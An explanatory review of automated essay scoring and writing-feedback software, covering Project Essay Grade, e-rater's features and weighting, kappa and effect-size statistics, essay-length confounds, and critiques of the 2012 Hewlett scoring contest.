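# Automated writing evaluation in education: what decades of evidence show, and what carries over to generative AI tutors

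## What automated writing evaluation is and how its effects are measured

Automated writing evaluation (AWE) is software that gives students feedback on a draft, usually with a score. It grew out of automated essay scoring (AES), which produces only a score, meant to match the one trained human raters would give. Both may well use the same scoring engine, the program that computes the score. In *Utility in a Fallible Tool*, a study of eight Californian middle schools, Grimes and Warschauer (2010) still distinguish the two because AES is used mostly for high-stakes tests, while AWE is used for teaching.

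Testing companies wanted automated scoring because human raters are expensive. A company has to recruit raters, teach them the scoring guide, certify them and keep checking that their marks stay consistent. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, reports in *R&D Connections* 21 that more than 655,000 people took the test in 2012. Each wrote two essays. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1993 estimate that scoring ten written answers cost about $30, compared with about one cent for multiple-choice questions of the same reliability.

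Teachers lacked time to mark essays. Page (2003), in *Project Essay Grade*, recalled that one writing assignment in an American high school often meant 150 papers to mark. In 1988, 80 percent of sampled twelfth graders reported writing less than one paper a week across all their courses. Teachers whom Grimes and Warschauer interviewed said that without some help they commonly took a week or more to return essays, by which time most students had lost interest in the comments. With AWE, the student submits a draft online, gets a score and comments within seconds, and can revise and resubmit before the teacher looks at it. The hope was that fast comments would let teachers assign more writing and that more practice would make students better writers, but either assumption could be wrong.

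### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page, a former English teacher who had become a professor of educational psychology, began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020) take his 1966 article on the project as the starting point of the field. Page argued in the article that a computer could relieve teachers of some marking and give students a quick response to several drafts. He also wrote a sample of the kind of comment he thought programmers could almost produce already. It included a list of misspellings, the criticism "You overuse the words interesting, good, nice", and a note that the title was missing.

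The obstacle was getting essays into the machine. Clerks had to type every one onto punched cards, few students had access to a computer, and PEG lay idle through the 1970s and early 1980s. Personal computers revived it. For a test in the 1990s, ETS gave Page's team 1,014 scored essays from a licensing examination for teachers, to tune the program, and kept the judges' scores for another 300 to itself until the end. PEG's scores for those 300 correlated at about 0.88 with the average of six human judges, as Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, reported. (A correlation of 1.0 is a perfect match. Two single judges typically reach 0.50 or 0.60 with each other.)

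Competitors arrived in the same decade. The Intelligent Essay Assessor uses a statistical summary of how words relate to one another across documents. Its lead researcher, Thomas Landauer, told Education Week (1998) that agreement between human and machine was "about exactly the same as between two humans". Vantage Learning sold IntelliMetric. ETS built e-rater, which computes its score from measured features of the text. ETS first used it in a high-stakes exam in 1999, for the GMAT, a business-school admission test (Education Week, 2014).

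In the 2000s, schools began using the engines in classrooms. ETS built e-rater into Criterion, and Vantage Learning's MY Access! used IntelliMetric. By 2010, Criterion and MY Access! were the two most established AWE systems in American schools. But Beigman Klebanov and Madnani judge that the technology's most visible use has been standardized testing, which was not the main use Page had imagined.

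Later scoring systems used neural networks, which learn patterns from scored essays without a designer's list of features. They often predict human scores better than the older statistical models, but their scores for individual essays are hard to explain. For that reason, e-rater still used a variant of linear regression in 2020. Large language models, which are trained to produce text, came next. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared their scores with those of human assessors on academic texts that graduate students wrote in English as a second language. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) used generative AI in the scoring process.

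### What matters in writing and what a machine can count

Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words. A prox, now usually called a proxy, is something a computer can measure that tends to go along with the trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Page never supposed that PEG, which relied on proxes, understood an essay.

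The procedure was simple enough to describe in full. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The program counted 30 proxies in each essay, and a regression (a statistical method that finds the best weight for each count) combined them into a prediction of the teachers' judgment. Some proxies did far better than others:

| Proxy | Correlation with the teachers' judgment |
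|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Number of words from a list of common words | −0.48 |

All 30 together correlated at 0.71 with the human judgment. Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays, applied them to 138 others, and printed the correlations among five judges under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" He thought that for practical purposes nobody could tell, and he was nearly right. The four teachers' scores correlated with each other at about 0.55 on average and with the computer's at about 0.50, though one pair of teachers had a lower correlation than any pair that included the computer. The program achieved this even though, by Page's own account, it largely ignored word order.

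Page and Petersen (1995), in *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, sorted objections to computer essay grading into three kinds. The humanistic objection is that a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does, so its judgment should be disregarded. The defensive objection is that the software works only on essays written in good faith, and that a playful or hostile student can fool it. The construct objection is that the computer counts things that aren't important in an essay, so the score does not measure the construct, here the ability to write well.

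There was already an example to support the defensive objection. A Connecticut student told Viadero that PEG had given a high score to a grammatical but nonsensical essay about the danger of rabid aardvarks. Page's side replied that few students would risk this in a real test, and that the program could flag odd essays for a person to read.

High agreement with human raters is weak evidence about what an automated score measures. Page answered the construct objection by noting that testing companies decide which human raters to invite back by checking whether their scores correlate with those of other raters, and he argued that the same test should be good enough for a program. Attali and Burstein (2006), writing from inside ETS, seem to have the right answer to this. They argue in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that a program that measured only essay length could agree with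 human raters almost as well as they agree with each other, yet nobody would call it a valid measure of writing. Students and teachers also have a reason to care about such proxies, since longer essays and longer words are easy to produce on demand.

### Does the score match human scores?

Studies of these systems measure three things that are easily confused: whether the system's scores match human scores, whether the revised draft is better, and whether the student writes better next time without the tool. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

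Matching human scores is the easiest to test, because it needs only essays that people have already scored. Suppose a human rater and an engine both score ten essays from 1 to 4. The numbers are invented, and the last row is for a useless engine that gives every essay a 3.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
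| Engine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Useless engine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical scores. For the real engine, it is 6 of 10, or 60 percent. Agreement within one point also includes essays whose scores differ by one. The real engine reaches 90 percent on this measure, since only essay J is further off. But the useless engine also reaches 90 percent, because it is easy to come within a point on a short scale where most essays land in the middle.

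Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard measure in the field, deals with this by comparing the disagreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the human's score and the engine's score on each essay. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the total expected if the same scores were paired at random. (The full definition also divides every squared gap by a constant, which cancels.) The real engine is one point off on essays A, D and H, which add 1 each, and two points off on J, which adds 4, for a total of 7. If the engine's ten scores were shuffled among the essays, the total would average 13.8, so kappa is 1 − 7/13.8, or 0.49. For the useless engine, both totals are 9, so kappa is 0.

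Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If the engine had given essay J a 3 instead of a 2, exact agreement would still be 60 percent, but kappa would rise to 0.70.

That figure is the customary pass mark. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the widely used rules of thumb: a kappa of at least 0.70, a drop of less than 0.10 from the kappa between two human raters, and average human and machine scores that differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their average.) The invented engine passes on the averages but fails on kappa. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses a common set of labels under which 0.49 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.80 or above as "almost perfect". Such cut-offs are conventions, and Liu and colleagues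 call the choice "rather arbitrary".

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how the scores are distributed. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* reports agreement within one point alongside kappa because both the human and the machine scores in that study clustered near the average. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats exact agreement as the less reliable statistic, also because of uneven distributions. Reporting several measures therefore seems sensible. Even then, an engine can have a high kappa and still score poorly. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question with a kappa of 0.86 on which the automated scores were poor predictors of the "true" score, meaning the average that a great many raters would give. They reached 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction.

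### Does the student's writing improve?

Researchers measure a tool's effect by comparing students who used it with students who did not, because agreement statistics don't measure that effect. They report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average results in standard deviations. This lets them compare a study that used a 4-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale.

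In an invented example with two classes of 20, the class with the software improves from an average of 2.8 to 3.5, a gain of 0.7, while the other improves from 2.9 to 3.2, a gain of 0.3. If the standard deviation before the experiment was 0.8, the effect size is (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.5. This version, Cohen's *d*, runs slightly high in small samples, so researchers often reduce it slightly to get Hedges' *g*, here 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 would move a student from the middle of a class to above roughly 69 percent of it. Comparing only the final scores (3.5 and 3.2) would have given a smaller effect, 0.375, because the class with the software started behind.

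Whether an effect of 0.5 is large depends on the effects it is compared with. In their meta-analysis *Automated feedback and writing*, which pools the results of many studies, Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer (2023) called effects below 0.23 small and those above 0.60 large because these values divided the effects in their collection into thirds. An average across studies also needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall.

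An effect size doesn't show which piece of writing the researchers scored. Some studies score the same text after the student has used the feedback (a revision outcome), while others score a new text written without feedback (a transfer outcome). Revision outcomes can improve even if the student learns nothing. If the software marks every misspelling and supplies the correction, the next draft will have fewer misspellings, but the student may spell no better in the next essay. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani suggest that improving the text and improving the writer can even conflict, because a quick correction is good for the text, while finding and fixing the error oneself may be better for the writer. They draw a comparison with long division, which schools cared less about after calculators arrived.

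The two outcomes also need different studies. Second drafts tend to improve anyway, so a revision study needs a comparison group that revises without the software. A transfer study has to separate the tool's effect from everything else that happens to students over a term, ideally by randomly assigning students to use it, which makes the study slower and more expensive.

Fleckenstein and colleagues were surprised to find a larger average effect on new texts (0.65) than on revised ones (0.27), since revised texts benefit directly from the feedback. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, so it would be rash to conclude that AWE improves students' writing skills more than the texts they revise with it.

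## How e-rater turned an essay into a score

ETS disclosed more about e-rater than its competitors did about their engines. IntelliMetric extracts about 400 features from an essay, but its developer did not publicly identify them (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007, *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*). Attali and Burstein describe the second version of e-rater, from 2003, in enough detail that a reader can follow an essay through it by hand.

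The first version could extract 50 to 60 features, including the number of verbs such as "would" and "might". For each essay question, or prompt, a regression kept the 8 to 12 features that best predicted human scores on a sample of essays. Different prompts therefore ended up with somewhat different features, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, explain. Attali and Burstein thought this kind of variation made scores less valid. With so many overlapping features, the same one could raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, even though human raters normally apply a single scoring guide to every prompt in a test. Version 2 uses the same ten features throughout. (Ben-Simon and Bennett list twelve, because they include the number of words and a measure of word repetition.)

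### The ten features

Four of the features count errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and style. To detect grammar errors, the program counts how often pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech occur in a large body of edited text. It then looks in the student's essay for pairs that are much rarer in edited text than expected, such as "this books". The style errors include repeated words, passive sentences, and very long or very short sentences, though few of these are errors in the ordinary sense.

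A long essay naturally contains more errors than a short one, so e-rater divides each count by the number of words. That leaves a lopsided distribution, in which a few essays have very high error rates and many have none. To even it out, the program adds 1 to the count and takes a logarithm:

$$\text{error feature} = \log\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{words}}$$

Adding 1 to the error count has the side effect of favoring longer essays, as Attali and Burstein acknowledge. An error-free 200-word essay gets an error rate of 1/200, while an error-free 400-word essay gets a better rate of 1/400.

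For the organization feature, a separate program trained on essays that people had annotated divides the text into discourse units: introductory material, a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. The feature measures how far these units are from those of a standard five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three middle paragraphs that each make a point and support it, and a conclusion. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, put the target at eight units: the introduction, six for the body and the conclusion. Adding a fourth main point does not raise the score. The development feature is the average length of the units in words.

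Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, criticizes both features because writing many rambling sentences doesn't develop an idea. The five-paragraph assumption is also a problem, because a student who spends a whole essay on one point, answering objections as they come up, may organize it very well and still be missing half the units. Attali and Burstein defend the assumption by arguing that tests and classrooms mostly ask for persuasive or informative essays, which usually contain these elements. They also present the feature as only one possible use of the discourse units.

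Two more features measure vocabulary in general, one by how common the essay's words are in English and the other by their average length in characters. Perelman complains that these features favor "plethora" over "many" and "egregious" over "bad", against the advice of most style guides.

The last two features compare the essay's words with those in sample essays on the same prompt that human raters have already scored. After dropping some function words, e-rater gives each remaining word a weight:

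$$w_i = \frac{F_i}{F_{\max}} \times \log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, $F_{\max}$ is the count for the essay's most frequent word, $N$ is the number of sample essays, and $N_i$ is the number of those that contain the word. Suppose the prompt asks whether schools should lengthen the school year. If 6 of 300 sample essays contain "harvest", the logarithm is log(300/6), or 3.91. If a student uses "harvest" twice and the most frequent word in the essay occurs 8 times, the weight of "harvest" is 2/8 × 3.91 = 0.98. If all 300 sample essays contain "school", its weight is zero however often the student repeats it, because log(1) is 0.

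The program calculates weights in the same way for all the sample essays at each score level, from 1 to 6, taken together. It then measures how similar the essay's list of weights, $a$, is to each level's list, $b$, using the cosine:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of word weights have the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. In an example with only three words, an essay with the weights 1, 0 and 2 has a cosine of 0.89 with a score level whose weights are 2, 1 and 2, but only 0.40 with one whose weights are 0, 2 and 1. One feature is the score level with the highest cosine. The other is the cosine with the top level, which measures how closely the essay's vocabulary resembles that of the best essays.

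### From ten numbers to one score

The features have different units, so e-rater standardizes each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then takes a weighted average of the ten results and rescales it so that the scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's.

An imaginary 300-word essay on the vacation prompt has an introduction, three main points and support for two of them, but no conclusion, which makes six units of 50 words each. It contains 2 grammar errors, no usage errors, 5 errors in mechanics and 14 in style. The table reverses the signs of the error features so that higher is better; for grammar, the value is −log(3/300), or 4.61. All the numbers are invented, but the weights follow the pattern that Attali and Burstein report.

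| Feature | This essay | Average | Standard deviation | Standardized value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.61 | 4.21 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Usage | 5.70 | 5.00 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 8% | 0.080 |
| Mechanics | 3.91 | 4.41 | 1.00 | −0.5 | 7% | −0.035 |
| Style | 3.00 | 3.40 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 5% | −0.025 |
| Organization (units short of eight) | −2 | −3 | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.135 |
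| Development (words per unit) | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.080 |
| Vocabulary index | 58 | 55 | 6 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.035 |
| Word length | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 7% | −0.035 |
| Closest score level | 4 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Similarity to best essays | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 7% | −0.035 |

The contributions add up to 0.24. If these totals average 0 across the sample essays, with a standard deviation of 0.60, this essay is 0.24/0.60 = 0.4 standard deviations above average. Human scores in Attali and Burstein's data averaged 3.67, with a standard deviation of 1.31, so the essay gets 3.67 + 0.4 × 1.31 = 4.19, which rounds to 4.

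Now the student adds a 50-word conclusion and 50 words of support for the third point, without making any new errors. The essay now has all eight units, so organization rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and contributes another 0.27. Development stays at 50 words per unit. The four error features add about 0.10 in total, because the same errors are spread over 400 words. If the vocabulary features don't change, the total is 0.61 and the score is 5.0. The student may well have improved the essay, but the score would be the same if the new support were weak, as long as the program classified it as support.

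Attali and Burstein deliberately matched the spread of e-rater's scores to that of human scores. An ordinary regression produces scores that bunch more closely around the average, which generally raises agreement with human raters. Attali and Burstein gave up that advantage because e-rater served as a second rater alongside a person on the GMAT, and they thought both raters' scores should vary equally.

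The weights can come from a regression or from expert judgment. In the regressions, organization and development generally had the highest weights. Organization accounted for 33 percent of the total weight in the seventh-grade model and 22 percent in the model for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Attali and Burstein found that the exact weights made little difference to agreement with human raters, and a single fixed set did about as well as weights fitted to each prompt. Test developers could also build a model without a large set of scored essays. For one GRE task, they set the weights by judgment and used five benchmark essays to set the scale.

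Ben-Simon and Bennett had two committees of writing experts choose the weights, using essays from a national American assessment. The committees chose very similar weights at first, but their choices diverged after the researchers showed one committee the weights from a regression. That committee's final model generally scored essays much as the statistical models did, while the other committee's model differed from them in many consistent ways. The researchers suggest that experts start from the statistical weights and adjust them only somewhat.

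### Truth and argument

None of the ten features measures whether a claim is true or whether a conclusion follows from the reasons. In a student essay about careers that Attali and Burstein print, the story of a doctor who was unhappy in her job and later became a teacher is labeled "Support". The story would count equally if the student had made the doctor up, or if it had nothing to do with the main point but the program still labeled it "Support".

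Word order has little effect on the two topic features. "Children learn more in school than on vacation" and "children learn more on vacation than in school" contain the same words, so they have the same weights and cosines. Only the error detector and the discourse program use word order, and neither checks which of the two sentences the rest of the essay supports.

These topic features also counted for little, averaging 15 percent of the weight. Even on GMAT prompts that ask the student to criticize a flawed argument, the other eight features had more than 70 percent of the weight. In the models for grades 7, 11 and 12, the weight for similarity to the best essays rounded to zero. Attali and Burstein infer that once an engine has measured structure well, the specific words matter little for many types of prompt. But they also found that the topic features were very unreliable from one essay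 to the next, and an unreliable measure of content would get a low weight even if content mattered a great deal to the raters.

Later comparisons suggest that e-rater weighted the qualities of an essay differently than human raters did. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 study by Ramineni and Williamson, who found that e-rater seemed to give too much weight to organization and development, to penalize language errors less than human raters did, and occasionally to give too little weight to content.

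### Agreement and reliability

Attali and Burstein tested version 2 of e-rater on more than 25,000 essays, written on 64 prompts by American students in grades 6 to 12 and people taking the GMAT or TOEFL. Two trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 6. The researchers fitted the models to the first rater's scores, then checked whether e-rater's scores matched the second rater's better or worse than the first rater's did.

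In nine of the ten groups of essays, e-rater agreed with the second rater at least as well as the first rater did. The exception was the GMAT task on flawed arguments, where one would expect the lack of any measure of reasoning to hurt most. The human benchmark wasn't high, though, with a kappa between the two raters below 0.40 in nine groups. (This is apparently unweighted kappa, which gives no credit for a near miss, so it isn't comparable with the customary pass mark of 0.70 for quadratic weighted kappa.) Dropping both topic features left e-rater with no information about the subject of the essay, but barely changed its agreement with the second rater.

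Another way to test a scoring method is to compare its scores on two essays by the same student. The scores should be similar if they reflect the student's ability to write and not just luck with the topic or the rater. Attali and Burstein did this for almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12, who had each submitted two essays on different prompts. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, about the same as the average of two human raters, at 0.58. E-rater also had a higher correlation than a single rater in six of the seven grades.

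The researchers then asked whether e-rater and the human raters were consistent about the same thing. They correlated e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on the other and corrected for the unreliability of both:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{e-rater}} \times r_{\text{human}}}}$$

The correlation between e-rater and human scores was 0.97 after correction for unreliability. With reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.58, this implies an observed correlation of about 0.57. Attali and Burstein conclude that e-rater and human raters measure virtually the same construct.

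This goes too far. For comparison, they cite a 1979 study in which a multiple-choice test of written English, which required no writing, had a corrected correlation of 0.90 with essay scores. Good writers tend to be good at many related skills, so tests of different skills can rank students similarly. The reliability figure has a similar weakness, since a student who always writes long, five-paragraph essays will get consistent scores for that habit.

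Measures from outside the test would be more convincing, but they are scarce. Powers and colleagues compared GRE essay scores with other signs of writing skill, such as grades in courses that required writing and samples of coursework. Scores from human raters and from the first version of e-rater both correlated modestly with these measures, but e-rater's correlations were somewhat weaker.

### The essay-length baseline

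Attali and Burstein warned about programs that measure only length, so e-rater has to do more than that. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) found that a 1999 version explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length predicted. A 2001 version did significantly better because it relied more on topic and vocabulary.

Attali and Burstein say they took great care to make the features of version 2 relatively independent of length. Lee and colleagues' data allow a check on this. They had 930 TOEFL essays, each with human scores and twelve e-rater features. The number of words correlated with the overall human score at 0.90, which was higher than for any other feature. (The researchers chose more than half of the essays to cover the full range of scores, which probably pushed the correlations up.) They then recalculated the correlations with length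 held constant, which in effect compares essays of equal length:

| Feature | Correlation with human score | With length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Development | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Vocabulary index | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Word length | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Similarity to best essays | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Mechanics | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Organization lost most of its predictive power, and development became a slightly negative predictor. With length held constant, the development feature correlated −0.15 with the separate score that human raters had given these essays for development. The mechanics feature was the best measure of the quality it was named for. It correlated 0.59 with the raters' separate score for mechanics, and 0.43 with length held constant.

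The trouble with organization and development is that together they reflect essay length. Organization depends on the number of discourse units, and development is the average number of words per unit. The number of units multiplied by their average length is the length of the essay, so an engine that gives high weights to both features takes account of length even if it never uses the word count directly. Perelman notes that two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, later found the link so strong that they could replace both features with the number of words.

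ETS could limit the effect of essay length. In the twelve-feature version, developers often set the weight for the number of words by judgment, so that it wouldn't dominate the score. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) gave all the features equal weights. The scores were just as reliable, and their correlation with length was significantly lower. This seems a good reason to use equal weights, at least where students know how the engine works and can pad their essays.

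Still, length is relevant to writing ability. Lee and colleagues point out that in a 30-minute test, fluency often dominates human judgments of quality, and that a student who can fill two pages with sensible prose in that time has shown a real skill. Perelman replies that the skill belongs to an artificial task, since hardly anyone outside a test has to write immediately on a general topic they haven't thought about. In the data Perelman assembled from College Board reports and MIT writing assessments, length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. Weights that suit a timed exam could therefore work badly for scoring homework, for which students may have several days and a word limit.

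## The 2012 contest between scoring engines and human raters

Attali and Burstein were testing their own employer's engine. In 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a contest that compared engines from nine companies, including ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill, on the same essays. Six states supplied eight sets of essays from their exams, 22,029 in all, which human raters had already scored. The companies received 60 percent of the essays, with their scores, to train their engines. The contest then compared the engines with human raters on 4,343 other essays, between 304 and 601 from each set.

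Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner presented the results that April in *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays*. They concluded that, overall, the engines could produce scores similar to those of human raters. The university went further in its press release, describing "virtually identical levels of accuracy", as did Inside Higher Ed with the headline "A Win for the Robo-Readers". In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) argues that the data don't support even the paper's more modest claim, and that Shermis and Hamner should consider retracting it.

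Shermis and Hamner reported exact agreement, agreement within one point, kappa with and without quadratic weights, and correlation. On quadratic weighted kappa, the engines did well. (Set 2 has two rows because raters gave each essay one score for content and style and another for grammar, spelling and punctuation.)

| Essay set | Official score | Two human raters | Median engine | Range of engines |
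|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two scores | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, content and style | First rater's score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First rater's score | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | Higher of two scores | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | Higher of two scores | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
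| 7 | Sum of two scores | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | Sum, with some essays rescored | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

The median engine had a higher kappa than the pair of human raters in five of the nine rows. On exact agreement, the human raters beat even the best engine in six rows and tied with it in a seventh.

Agreement within one point was nearly useless on the contest's many short scales, where both human raters and engines often reached 99 percent. Companies still advertise the measure. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) carries the vendor's November announcement that its software came within one point of the official score on 98.3 percent of 1,764 answers to Texas exam questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, a program that gave every answer a 1 would reach 100 percent. CoGrader's software matched the official score exactly on 80.4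 percent of the answers, a more informative figure.

### The resolved score

The kappas for human raters and for engines don't measure the same thing. Shermis and Hamner compared the human raters with each other, but they compared each engine with the "resolved score", the official score derived from the human ratings. In sets 3 to 6, the resolved score was the higher of the two ratings when they differed by a point. (The contest's documentation gave this rule only for sets 5 and 6. Perelman inferred it for sets 3 and 4 from the training data.)

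Perelman illustrates the problem with an essay whose true score, the average of a great many raters, is 3.4. Two raters will probably give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and in three of those four cases the resolved score is 4. The four cases aren't equally likely, though. If each rater independently gives a 3 with a probability of 60 percent and a 4 with a probability of 40 percent, the result is:

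| First rater | Second rater | Probability | Resolved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 36% | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 24% | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 24% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16% | 4 |

The two raters agree 52 percent of the time. An engine that always rounds this essay up to 4 matches the resolved score 64 percent of the time, so it looks more reliable than the raters, even though 3 is closer to the truth. An engine that gave the essay a 3 would match the resolved score only 36 percent of the time.

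The published averages fit this account. In set 5, the two raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, and the resolved scores averaged 2.51. Every engine averaged higher than either rater, at 2.44 to 2.54.

But the rule accounts for only part of the engine's advantage in the example. If the target were a single rater's score, an engine that always gave a 3 would still match it 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent agreement between the two raters. Two people who each waver between 3 and 4 will often disagree, and an engine that always picks the likelier score will match either of them more often. The rule also can't explain the pattern of results. Human raters beat every engine in sets 3 and 4, where the rule applied, and the median engine beat the human raters in sets 1, 7 and 8, where it didn't.

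In those three sets, the engines had a different advantage. The resolved score was generally the sum of two ratings, and a sum is a steadier target than one person's rating because some of the raters' errors cancel out. A fairer benchmark is how well a third human rater would have matched the sum. If any two raters correlate at $r$, and the third is as good as the others, the expected correlation is:

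$$r_{\text{third}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

In set 8, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.61, so a third rater would have reached about 0.68. The median engine reached 0.70. In sets 1 and 7, a third rater would be expected to reach 0.78, and the median engine reached 0.80 in set 1 and 0.78 in set 7. On this evidence, the median engine ranked the essays in these sets about as well as another human rater would have.

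Exact agreement was biased in favor of the human raters instead. In set 1, each rater chose among six scores, but the engines had to predict the sum of two raters' scores, which could take any of eleven values from 2 to 12. The two raters gave the same score to 64 percent of the essays, while the best engine matched the sum exactly for 47 percent. Perelman counts this difference in the human raters' favor, although the engines had the harder task.

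Set 2 allows a direct comparison without correction, because the resolved score was simply the first rater's score, and both the second rater and the engines were measured against it. For content and style, the second rater's kappa was 0.80 and the best engine's was 0.74. Exact agreement was 76 percent for the second rater and between 55 and 70 percent for the engines. The second rater also had a higher kappa than every engine for grammar and spelling. These results come from only one essay question, but it was a traditional argumentative one.

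Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. Perelman points out that nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures produce 405 results, some of which will look impressive by luck. That is a good reason not to quote the best engine's result, though it matters less for the median. Shermis later told Inside Higher Ed that major vendors, including McGraw-Hill and Pearson, had required him not to run statistical tests on the data, a condition the original paper did not disclose. Perelman also criticizes the paper for not mentioning how many engines missed the customary pass mark of 0.70. Of the 81 quadratic weighted kappas for engines, 28 were below it, compared with one of the nine for human raters.

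### Essays that weren't essays

In half of the essay sets (3 to 6), students answered a question about a passage, and the scoring guides rewarded only how well they understood it, not how well they wrote. In set 6, students had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there. The guide for raters listed the obstacles, including flammable gases, violent winds and a law against flying airships over the area. Perelman had taken only one programming class, in 1967, but was fairly confident he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key words and phrases.

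Most of the answers were also short. The average length in sets 3 to 7 ranged from 99 to 173 words, less than a typed page, and only sets 1, 2 and 8 averaged more than 360. Jaison Morgan, a senior manager of the project, told Perelman that the team had spent three months asking every state for longer essays. Morgan admitted that some sets were shorter than the team wanted, but defended them because the states themselves classified such answers as essays. This is a fair excuse for the organizers, but it doesn't make the results apply to longer writing.

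Perelman complained that the organizers removed all the paragraph breaks, which left the engines unable to judge how a student had divided an essay into paragraphs. This complaint is less damaging because the states' raters had presumably scored the original papers, so the change probably handicapped the engines.

The short answers are a bigger problem for the "virtually identical" claim than the paragraph breaks are. Set 5, where the median engine had one of its two widest leads in kappa, was a reading test. In the three sets with longer essays, the median engine ranked essays about as well as a human rater in two and clearly worse in the third. These results were respectable for software in 2012, but "virtually identical" exaggerated them.

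### Errors that averages hide

An engine can match human raters well overall and still misjudge one group of students. Suppose 1,000 students take a test on which human scores have a standard deviation of one point. The engine matches the human score for 900 of them but scores the other 100, all from the same country, one point too high. Its average is only 0.1 points too high, which is within the customary limit of 0.15 standard deviations. Every score is within one point of the human score, and quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.95. The engine passes all the usual checks, and nobody would notice the problem without comparing the groups.

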